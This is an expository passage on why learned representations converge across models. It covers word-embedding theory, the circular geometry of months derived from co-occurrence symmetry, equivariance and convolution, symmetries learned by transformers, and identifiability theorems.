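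Word2vec came with several useful settings, some of which its papers hardly mentioned. It gives nearby context words more weight than distant ones, randomly skips very frequent words, and draws its fake contexts from a flattened distribution, in which each word's count is raised to the power 0.75. None of these settings requires a neural network. For example, the flattened distribution can be used in the formula for PMI, where it keeps rare context words from getting inflated scores. That change alone raised the accuracy of positive PMI on grammatical analogies from 44.3% to 53.5%.

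Levy and colleagues transferred these settings wherever they could and built 672 sets of word vectors from the same Wikipedia text, using positive PMI, SVD, word2vec and GloVe. They tested the vectors on six collections of similarity judgments and two of analogies, choosing the settings on one half of each collection and measuring performance on the other. No method was consistently best. SVD averaged higher than word2vec on word similarity when the context was two or five words on each side. Word2vec beat positive PMI by only 3.7 points on an analogy test from Google, but by about 11 points on a test of purely grammatical analogies, perhaps because it gives extra weight to frequent words such as "the" and "had".

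Baroni's group compared a partly tuned word2vec with count-based methods in their plain form. The group also used the textbook version of SVD, which sets the word vectors to $U_d\Sigma_d$ and the context vectors to $V_d$. Splitting the singular values evenly between the two, as $U_d\sqrt{\Sigma_d}$ and $V_d\sqrt{\Sigma_d}$, works much better. With two context words on each side, the even split averaged 0.611 on word similarity, compared with 0.551 for the textbook version.

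That gap exists even though both versions give exactly the same products $\vec w\cdot\vec c$. The optimum that Levy and Goldberg derived fixes only these products, but people normally use the word vectors alone. One can stretch the word vectors almost arbitrarily if the context vectors compensate, as in the two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues.

The counts don't select one of the solutions, but gradient training can. Let the rows of $W$ and $C$ hold the word and context vectors. When training minimizes the squared error in very small steps, the difference $W^\top W-C^\top C$ stays constant, so starting it at zero forces the even division. The text determines the products of word and context vectors, but the similarities among words also depend on the starting values and the training method.

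### Which approximation word2vec learns

For a simplified version of word2vec, the whole solution is known. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, gave each word a single vector for both roles and replaced the objective with an approximation that holds for small vectors. Write $x$ for the product of the vectors of words $i$ and $j$. Up to a constant factor, the pair then contributes

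$$(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)\frac{x^2}{4}-(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)\,x$$

to the error. This is lowest at

$$x=M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

$M^\star$ is close to PMI when the PMI is small, but it always lies between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "December" it is 1.56, compared with a PMI of 2.08. For two words that never occur together it is −2, where the PMI is minus infinity. The limit matters because a least-squares fit to the PMI table is determined mostly by pairs that hardly ever occur, and the resulting vectors perform poorly.

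With a suitable weighting of the pairs, the total error becomes, apart from constants, $\lVert WW^\top-M^\star\rVert_F^2$. The best solution uses the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If $v_1,v_2,\dots$ are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, and these are positive, word $i$ gets the vector

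$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\right).$$

Unless there is a tie at the cutoff, all the best solutions are rotations or reflections of this one, which leave every similarity unchanged. Two runs with different random starts that both reach the optimum must therefore produce the same similarities. In this case, the counts and settings fully explain the convergence because they determine the representation.

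When training starts from very small vectors, the model learns the directions one at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia. It closely matched word2vec in how learning progressed, which directions it learned and how it scored on standard tests. Each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognizable topic.

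Other familiar patterns in word vectors come from this table. For example, the vectors roughly satisfy equations such as king − man + woman = queen. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that this pattern is already present in the top eigenvectors of a closely related matrix of co-occurrence ratios.

### Why the months lie on a circle

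Many language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from co-occurrence counts. They assume translation symmetry, which means that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February should then have the same value of $M^\star$ as June and July, and so should December and January, because the calendar wraps around.

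A smaller example with four seasons shows how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose that $M^\star$ is 1.0 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.2&-0.6&0.2\\0.2&1.0&0.2&-0.6\\-0.6&0.2&1.0&0.2\\0.2&-0.6&0.2&1.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry brought round to the front. A matrix of this form is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are easy to check by multiplication:

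| Eigenvector | Pattern over the year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---:|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 0.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | cosine, one cycle | 1.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | sine, one cycle | 1.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | two cycles | 0 |

To get the embedding, scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant pattern adds the same number, 0.45, to every season, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The last pattern adds nothing. On the two remaining axes, the seasons have the coordinates

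- winter: (0.89, 0)
- spring: (0, 0.89)
- summer: (−0.89, 0)
- autumn: (0, −0.89)

These four points lie on a circle of radius 0.89, in seasonal order. They form a circle because the cosine and sine patterns have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same scale. With unequal eigenvalues, the points would lie on an ellipse. The eigenvalues are equal because moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged but turns the cosine pattern into the sine pattern.

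The argument works for any number $n$ of words arranged in a ring. Let $c_m$ be the value of $M^\star$ for two words $m$ steps apart, and try the wave $v_j=e^{2\pi i jk/n}$, which completes $k$ cycles around the ring. Multiplying by the matrix gives

$$(Mv)_j=\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}c_m\,e^{2\pi i(j+m)k/n}=\left(\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}c_m\,e^{2\pi i mk/n}\right)v_j.$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $j$, so every such wave is an eigenvector, whatever the values of $c_m$. Since the distance from January to March is the same as from March to January, the waves with $k$ and $n-k$ cycles have the same eigenvalue. They combine into a cosine and a sine. Representations built from such waves are called Fourier features.

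The values of $c_m$ only decide how strong each wave is. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, which makes the slowest waves the strongest. The wave with one cycle a year gives the circle. Adding a wave with two cycles bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle. (A month's co-occurrence with itself does not fit the exponential curve, but changing the diagonal of the table adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors as they were.)

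### The same shapes in large language models

Karkada and colleagues measured the co-occurrence of 25,000 words in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the months come close to translation symmetry, meaning that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The resulting embeddings of the months form a circle, as predicted. They then gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal activity at the last token. The months formed a circle there too.

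Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that their representations form an open curve with ripples, which appears in both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B. The representations of the 48 contiguous US states vary smoothly with the states' positions on the map. Because slow waves dominate, a linear probe needs only a few components to recover an approximate date or location. Number tokens also have periodic features, and Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in their Fourier spectra in large language models, in GloVe and even in raw counts of how often each number occurs.

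*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026), by a different research group, re-derives the result for the months of the year and tests it on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The time between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The average cosine similarity between the predicted positions and the actual embeddings was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

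The mathematics covers word embeddings, while the match with large language models is an empirical finding. Language models also use word order and long context, which the co-occurrence table leaves out. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly connects the two by analysing a simplified model of next-word training. In that model, concepts emerge as the principal components of the data's statistics, which are the directions of greatest variation. Other studies cited by Karkada and colleagues find that language models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones. That would explain why the circle appears in both word embeddings and language models, but nobody has proved it for a full-sized language model.

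### Removing the months' shared contexts

Karkada and colleagues report that the circle survives when one removes all sentences in which two months co-occur, such as "the festival runs from June to July". This suggests that the circle does not come only from such sentences. In their experiment, they edited the co-occurrence table instead of deleting sentences. For every pair of months they set $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$, the value for unrelated words, which made all the month-to-month entries of $M^\star$ zero. This is a slightly different test, because deleting the sentences would also have removed some of the months' pairings with other words.

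With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The similarities between their vectors closely matched the original co-occurrence values, even though those values were no longer in the table.

The explanation is that the season affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words carry enough information to put the months in order. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in the table. Let $t$ be the time of year and let word $i$ be most common around time $t_i$:

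$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)].$$

The function $g$ is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Assume that words occur independently of one another once the time of year is given. Averaging over the year then gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,[1+K(t_i-t_j)],$$

where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over all times $u$. The PMI of any two seasonal words therefore depends only on how far apart their seasons are. This extends the translation symmetry from the months to all seasonal words, and the eigenvectors are again sines and cosines.

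The corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. If there are 1,000 such words, their part of the table has a million entries. The experiment blanked only 144 of these, too few to change the strongest eigenvectors much.

To test a prediction of the model, the researchers built embeddings from the twelve months and just ten seasonal words, still with the month-to-month entries set to zero, and recovered the order of the months. They couldn't recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which aren't tied to seasons.

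The circle also depends on the limited number of dimensions. In the idealized theory, vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce every entry of the table, including the zeros, and the circle would be lost. Limiting the dimensions preserves the circle because the vectors keep only patterns that many words share. The experiment therefore shows that the circle has a broad basis in the text, but that a learner can recover it from such indirect evidence only by compressing the text.

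### Structure in text and structure in the world

Word2vec, GloVe and SVD all receive much the same summary of the text, which records only how often pairs of words appear near each other, so their agreement may not mean that they discovered the same facts independently. People chose that summary, the size of the context and the correction for common words. Changing these choices can matter more than changing the algorithm. When Levy and colleagues widened the context from two words on each side to ten, all four methods they tested got worse at grammatical analogies, and positive PMI's score fell from 53.5% to 35.3%. They also suggest that positive PMI matched word2vec on these analogies in an earlier study because that study recorded the position of each context word only for PMI.

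The corpus is another human product, and some of its peculiarities appear in the geometry of word embeddings. "May" sits away from its place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. These distortions suggest that the embeddings represent what people write about time rather than time itself.

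The same mathematics applies to subjects that are largely human inventions, such as music. Symmetry in the data is enough to produce the shape of the embeddings, whether that symmetry comes from astronomy or from a composer's habits. Storan and colleagues counted how often chords occur near one another in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting all the chords up or down in pitch, or turning them upside down, leaves these counts nearly unchanged. The theory correctly predicts from this symmetry that the chord embeddings form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

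The text is still related to the world. People write about skiing in December because there is snow then in the places they write about, so the seasonal pattern has a physical cause. A learner that has only observed text can therefore learn real structure from it, depending on what the writers recorded.

The true positions of the stars are known, so a model's representations of them can be checked. Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, represents 188 stars and constellations roughly as points on a sphere. Storan and colleagues compared its representations with the real sky and found an average cosine similarity of 0.92. They then looked for the same structure in co-occurrence counts. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, how often two names co-occurred was essentially uncorrelated with how close the objects are in the sky (0.01), mostly because the names have other meanings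 there. In four stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 tokens, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.45. Embeddings from these guides had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled ones.

The researchers selected the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their counts were correlated with the sky, so the correlations partly result from that selection. The contrast with Wikipedia is still informative. The stars' positions are the same whatever the text, but word counts reflect them only if the writers describe the stars by where they are.

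## Symmetries that designers build into architectures

A symmetry in text, such as the regular spacing of the months, can shape word embeddings. Designers can also build a symmetry into a network before training. The best-known example is the convolutional network, which processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Networks that share such a design will have representations that are similar in some respects, whatever data they are trained on.

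### Equivariance and convolution

Moving a cat to the left changes many of the pixels in a photograph, but the photograph still shows the same cat. Let $g$ be a transformation of this kind, $x$ an input and $f$ a network or one of its layers. Then $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(gx)=g\,f(x),$$

which means that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. In the special case $f(gx)=f(x)$, called invariance, the output doesn't change at all. A program that draws an outline around the cat should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the cat. A program that only names the animal should be invariant.

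If a linear layer is equivariant to shifts, it must be a convolution. Take a signal of five pixels arranged in a ring, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. A linear map from five pixels to five outputs has 25 parameters. Switch on only the first pixel and call the output $(w_0,w_1,w_2,w_3,w_4)$. Switching on only the second pixel gives the same signal moved one place, so the output must also move one place, to $(w_4,w_0,w_1,w_2,w_3)$. The other three pixels work the same way. Every signal is a weighted sum of these five, so their outputs, written as columns, determine the whole map:

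$$W=\begin{pmatrix}w_0&w_4&w_3&w_2&w_1\\w_1&w_0&w_4&w_3&w_2\\w_2&w_1&w_0&w_4&w_3\\w_3&w_2&w_1&w_0&w_4\\w_4&w_3&w_2&w_1&w_0\end{pmatrix},\qquad y_i=\sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j .$$

The formula on the right, with indices counted around the ring, defines convolution. It applies one set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The symmetry reduces the 25 free parameters to five, and the matrix is circulant, like the table of the seasons. For example, the filter $(1,-1,0,0,0)$ marks edges by subtracting from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. It turns $(0,1,1,0,0)$ into $(0,1,0,-1,0)$, and if the input moves one place to the right, so does the output.

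Convolutional networks usually also set most of the weights to zero, so each output depends only on a few neighbouring pixels. Equivariance does not require this locality.

Convolution builds a human abstraction into a network, the idea that an object stays the same when it moves. Many convolutional networks average their final features over all positions. Apart from effects at the edges and from reduced resolution, such a network gives a picture and its shifted copy the same vector, even if its weights are random. The similarity tables of two such networks will therefore both show the two pictures as identical. The tables would match just as well on weather maps, where a storm over the sea means something different from the same storm over a city. The match is therefore no evidence that position is unimportant in the world.

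### Why invariance leads to Fourier features

A symmetry can also dictate what the weights look like. Consider a single unit with complex weights $w$ that outputs $|w\cdot x|^2$, and suppose that this output never changes when the five-pixel signal shifts. Shifting the signal one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so $w$ and its shifted copy must give the same output for every input. This is possible only if the two weight vectors are equal up to a factor $u$ of absolute value 1. Each weight is then $u$ times the one before it. Five steps lead back to the start, so $u^5=1$ and

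$$w_j=w_0\,e^{2\pi i jk/5}$$

for some whole number $k$. The weights form a Fourier wave with $k$ cycles, and the argument does not use any training data.

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove a version of this result for any finite group, a finite set of transformations that one can combine and undo. When the order of the transformations matters, as with the rotations and reflections of a triangle, the waves consist of matrices instead of single numbers. This proof depends only on the learner's invariance, whereas earlier proofs of this kind derived a unique representation from the statistics of the data.

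Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of inputs, with each pair made of random noise and a transformed copy of it. The objective rewarded networks for giving both members of a pair the same output. The researchers could reconstruct how the transformations combine using only the trained weights. The noise had no structure, so the symmetry came entirely from how the researchers made the pairs.

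The theorem assumes complex weights, which are unusual in practice, and for deep networks it covers only the first layer. It is an open question whether the theorem extends to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The theorem also doesn't cover Gabor filters, which are waves confined to a small patch of the image. Image networks typically learn these filters in their first layers, and the visual cortex has similar ones.

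Where the theorem applies, Fourier features show that a network is invariant, but not why. The invariance may come from the architecture, the objective or symmetric data.

### Learning the symmetry from data

Translation symmetry arguably exists in images themselves, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the frame. If so, networks without convolution should be able to learn the symmetry from examples.

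Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested this with fully connected networks, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel. The networks had to distinguish two kinds of synthetic images, one with a finer texture than the other. The images had sharp edges, and their statistics were the same at every position. To measure how local each unit's weights became, the researchers used

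$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 if a unit uses a single pixel and $1/D$ if it uses all $D$ pixels equally. About half of the 100 units came to respond to one small patch each. In larger networks, these patches covered the whole image, and the filters resembled those of a convolutional network that had learned the same task.

In a control experiment, the images had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. They were just as symmetric, but the units learned mixtures of Fourier waves instead of local filters, so the symmetry of the data does not determine which features a network learns. Pairwise correlations fully determine the statistics of such images, and under shift symmetry they form a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are Fourier waves. Ingrosso and Goldt traced the local filters to correlations among groups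 of four pixels.

The conditions were also favourable. The synthetic images wrapped around at the edges, which made their symmetry exact, and the researchers used ten million examples of signals with only 100 pixels. They acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure on ordinary photographs without extra help.

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) found that a training method called β-LASSO helps. It penalizes large weights and sets small ones to zero, which leaves the network with few connections. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

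| Network | Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Local filters, shared across positions | SGD | 87.05% |
| Local filters, separate for each position | SGD | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | SGD | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |

The fully connected network trained with SGD used pixels from all over the image, whereas training with β-LASSO left each unit with connections clustered in one neighbourhood. β-LASSO has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and it would work equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The locality must therefore have come from the photographs, but the network learned it only because β-LASSO favours few connections.

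The fully connected network did not learn to share filters across positions, which is the part of convolution that equivariance requires. Neyshabur left the problem of learning this sharing for later work. In this comparison, sharing adds 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, while locality adds 7.2.

### Equivariance in trained image classifiers

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how well 410 image classifiers respect shifts, rotations and similar transformations. If $g_t$ shifts an image by a distance $t$, they compute

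$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\,g_t^{-1}f(g_t x).$$

The image is shifted very slightly and run through the network, the shift is undone in the output, and the formula measures how fast the result changes. For a perfectly equivariant network, this value is zero. A classifier's final scores have no shift to undo, so for them the formula measures invariance.

More accurate classifiers had lower equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, whose designers did not aim for this symmetry. Larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced the equivariance error more than an architectural change intended to reduce it.

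Other parts of convolutional networks break the symmetry, which is why these networks do no better. Many layers reduce the resolution, for example by keeping every second pixel. This turns the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, but if the pattern first shifts by one pixel, to 0, 1, 0, 1, it becomes 0, 0. This effect, called aliasing, turns fine detail into a false coarse pattern. Gruver and colleagues identify aliasing as the main source of the errors and find that it also arises in the nonlinear steps of both types of network.

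These results support the reply that networks can learn the symmetry, with some qualifications. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and apply the same weights to each one, so they have some of convolution's weight sharing built in. Engineers also trained many of the classifiers on augmented data, which included altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones, with the original labels. Both types of network were less equivariant on medical images unlike the training data, so the learned symmetry was partly tied to familiar images.

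### Symmetries that transformers learn easily

Augmentation teaches some symmetries better than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify clouds of points in space. In one dataset, the classes differed only in properties such as the number of holes, so rotating, stretching or shearing a cloud never changed its class.

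The transformer learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale after seeing a few altered copies of each object. It needed many more copies for stretches and shears, and even then it did worse. The number of degrees of freedom probably explains only part of the difference. Combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling have seven, and volume-preserving linear transformations have eight, yet the transformer learned only the first group easily.

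Attention offers an explanation for the rotations. How much point $i$ draws on point $j$ depends on a score $x_i^\top B x_j$, where training determines the matrix $B$. If a rotation $R$ acts on all the points, the score becomes

$$(Rx_i)^\top B\,(Rx_j)=x_i^\top R^\top B R\,x_j .$$

If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, any rotation $R$ leaves the score unchanged, because $R^\top R$ is the identity. This does not work for shears, because they change the inner products between points. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that in transformers trained on rotated objects, the attention pattern hardly changed when an object rotated.

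Transformers are biased toward rotational symmetry, although nobody designed them to be. If two transformers both ignore orientation, this shared bias may be part of the reason, even though neither architecture enforces the symmetry.

### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 2 has equivariance built into its architecture, while AlphaFold 3 uses data augmentation instead. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes relaxing or dropping built-in symmetries as increasingly common, particularly in research on molecules.

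Data augmentation puts the designers' knowledge into the training data instead of the architecture. If engineers rotate every molecule at random, the network learns a symmetry that the engineers chose. The symmetry is real, because a molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, but the network did not have to discover it from unaltered observations.

The evidence on performance is mixed. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compares transformers with and without built-in equivariance and finds that the equivariant ones perform better for the same amount of training computation. Their advantage grows when data are scarce. But with data augmentation, an ordinary transformer can learn as much from a small dataset as an equivariant one if it goes through the data thousands of times.

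Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained several kinds of networks on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and the forces on atoms. For each kind, the error fell roughly as a power of the computation $C$,

$$L(C)\approx F\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was larger for networks with more elaborate built-in symmetry, so their relative advantage grew as computation increased. If all architectures had the same exponent, the ratio between their errors would stay constant. Adding a term to the objective that penalized violations of the symmetry did not bring the same benefit.

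Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept their models small enough to fit on a single graphics processor. Their unconstrained networks were not transformers, which had proved unstable on this task, so the results do not directly apply to AlphaFold 3. The tutorial advises against either always or never enforcing equivariance, which seems sensible given such results.

These studies measure errors rather than similarity between representations. But if networks without the built-in symmetry fall further behind as they grow, then large networks may not all capture a symmetry equally well, even when it exists in the world.

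### Similarity before training

Another way to find out what an architecture contributes is to compare untrained networks. Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang did this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with 14 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded each model's activity at the last token of each input. They computed linear CKA for all 91 pairs of models, then repeated the comparison with random parameters.

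Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar. They base this on the averages already mentioned, 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones.

Raw CKA is too unreliable to support this conclusion, because it is inflated when layers are wide and inputs are few. Models of this size typically have about 1,500 to 5,000 units in a layer, so with 800 inputs, unrelated features of equal variance would score between 0.65 and 0.86. The real chance level is probably lower, but estimating it requires a debiased score or shuffled pairs. Training may also change the chance level, so even the drop from 0.864 to 0.612 is hard to interpret. Usama and Chang mention the problem and subtract the mean from each unit's activity, but this does not remove the inflation.

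Their nearest-neighbour scores are more informative because width has little effect on them. The untrained models do represent the problems in similar ways, since they shared 59% of their neighbours, whereas unrelated models would share about 1% or less. Trained models shared 44%.

The input may explain much of this. An untrained transformer gives every token a random vector, and its attention is usually spread almost evenly over the preceding text. Its activity at the last token therefore contains something like an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the problem. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity between two problems depends mostly on the tokens they have in common:

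$$K(x_i,x_j)\approx c\sum_t p_i(t)\,p_j(t).$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the fraction of tokens in problem $i$ that are $t$, and $c$ is a constant. Any two untrained transformers would roughly agree on these values, even with different random vectors. The 800 problems come from four collections with distinct styles, so shared words alone would group many of them correctly. If this is right, the architecture mainly preserves similarity already in the text. One could test this explanation by subtracting the similarity due to shared words, as Cui and colleagues did with the similarity between raw images.

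The result also depends on the layer. Trained models scored 0.944 in the middle layers, higher than the untrained average. Usama and Chang also divided each trained model at the layer where a linear probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The models scored 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Training may therefore make models less alike near the output but not in the middle. A fair test would compare trained and untrained models at the same depth.

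At the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed vector, the score was 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies and infer that the similarity in later layers emerges through learning. But with 800 inputs and such wide layers, unrelated vectors should score well above zero. More likely, every problem ended with the same token, so the embedding layer produced the same vector each time and subtracting the mean left only zeros to compare.

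### A convolutional encoder that stayed apart

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026) provides the clearest apparent case of an architecture preventing convergence. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Each model in the study had an encoder that turned images into features and a predictor that used those features and the planned action to predict the next features. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope.

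The encoders came from three families of vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and one convolutional network, ResNet18. The predictor was always a six-layer transformer. To measure convergence, the researchers used mKNN to compare the predictors' internal activity with that of a reference model, which used the smallest DINOv2 encoder and planned well.

In most tasks, the predictors with SigLIP and MAE encoders became more similar to the reference during training. They did not simply inherit this similarity from their encoders, because agreement inside the predictors after one pass through the data was usually lower than agreement between the encoders, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictor with the ResNet encoder stayed far from the reference. In most tasks it also stayed far when SigLIP or MAE was the reference, and the gap remained after much longer training.

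The researchers conclude that architecture strongly constrains convergence, but their experiment can't establish this. All the predictors had the same architecture, so any effect of convolution must have come through the features they received. Each predictor also had to predict the future features of its own encoder, so the targets differed even though the objectives had the same form. A model trained to produce ResNet features may organize its activity differently because of that target.

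The ResNet version was also the worst planner in four of the five tasks. It succeeded in pushing a block into position 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. According to the Platonic hypothesis, weaker models should be less similar to good ones whatever their architecture, so the result fits that hypothesis as well as it fits an effect of convolution. The study had only one convolutional encoder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another that supports planning as well as the transformers do.

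## Shared objectives and shared training data

The predictors in the world-model study had different targets. When networks share both an objective and training data, mathematicians can sometimes prove how similar their representations must become. These proofs assume idealized training conditions, which real networks only partly meet.

### Equal predictions imply linearly related representations

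Most classifiers and language models have the same kind of final step. The network turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, each possible answer $y$ has a vector $g(y)$, and the predicted probability is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models make exactly the same predictions, an invertible linear map turns one model's $f$ into the other's.

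The proof is short. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, and divide their probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\bigl(g(a)-g(b)\bigr)\cdot f(x).$$

A second model with the same predictions, but with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, has the same left-hand side. Its right-hand side must therefore be the same too. Now choose $M$ pairs of answers and write the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ as the rows of a matrix $D$, with $D'$ for the second model. Then $Df(x)=D'f'(x)$, so

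$$f'(x)=D'^{-1}D\,f(x).$$

The matrices do not depend on $x$, so one linear map works for every input. They must be invertible, which requires at least $M+1$ possible answers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most about 2,000 numbers. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 numbers in its last layer has too few possible answers.

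The linear map can stretch and skew the representation, like the matrix $Q$ in the two-layer networks of Braun and colleagues. CCA would give the two models a perfect score, but CKA and mKNN might not. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly related than the three earlier layers they tested. They also trained pairs of contrastive image networks, which became more alike with more data and with wider hidden layers. The vectors they compared always had 64 numbers, so the usual inflation of similarity scores in wider representations doesn't explain the increase.

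This proof makes no assumption about how the data arise. Two models that make the same mistakes will have linearly related representations as well.

### Recovering the hidden variables behind the data

Other theorems connect the representation to the world by assuming that an unknown process $G$ turns hidden variables $z$, such as an object's position and the lighting, into each observation $x=G(z)$.

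Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for InfoNCE, a common contrastive objective. Training uses positive pairs, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and negative examples drawn at random. The network minimizes the average of

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}},$$

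where $\tilde x$ is the partner of $x$, the $x_i^-$ are the negatives, and $\tau$ is a fixed setting. This pulls partners together and pushes other inputs apart. The theorem assumes that:

- the hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere
- different hidden variables always produce different observations
- the partner's hidden variables $\tilde z$ are drawn from around $z$, with a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$
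- there are infinitely many negatives, and a sufficiently flexible network reaches the global minimum.

Write $h(z)=f(G(z))$ for the representation as a function of the hidden variables. With infinitely many negatives, the objective measures how far the true distribution of partners is from one proportional to $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. It is lowest when the two distributions match. Since all of the network's vectors have the same length, this forces

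$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=\tau\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z .$$

A map that preserves all inner products up to a constant can only rotate, reflect and rescale. Any two networks that reach the optimum therefore have the same similarities between inputs, and these match the similarities in the hidden variables.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten hidden variables and a random network as $G$. A linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variation in the hidden variables, compared with 67% for a regression on the raw observations. The regression on the learned representation still explained at least 98% when they used distributions that violated the assumptions. Recovery failed when the hidden variables as a whole were more tightly clustered than the positive pairs, because related and unrelated inputs then looked the same.

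Ordinary classification can have a similar effect. Reizinger and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that almost any classification task is enough to recover the hidden variables up to a linear map, again assuming the data come from a certain type of process.

Several of these assumptions fail for real data. A photograph doesn't show what is behind the sofa, so different scenes can produce the same image. Photographs of dogs are far more common than photographs of aardvarks, so the hidden variables are not evenly spread. Training also uses a limited number of negatives and stops short of the global minimum. The choice of a sphere is based partly on how networks are built rather than on facts about the world. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) justifies it by the convention of scaling contrastive representations to length 1.

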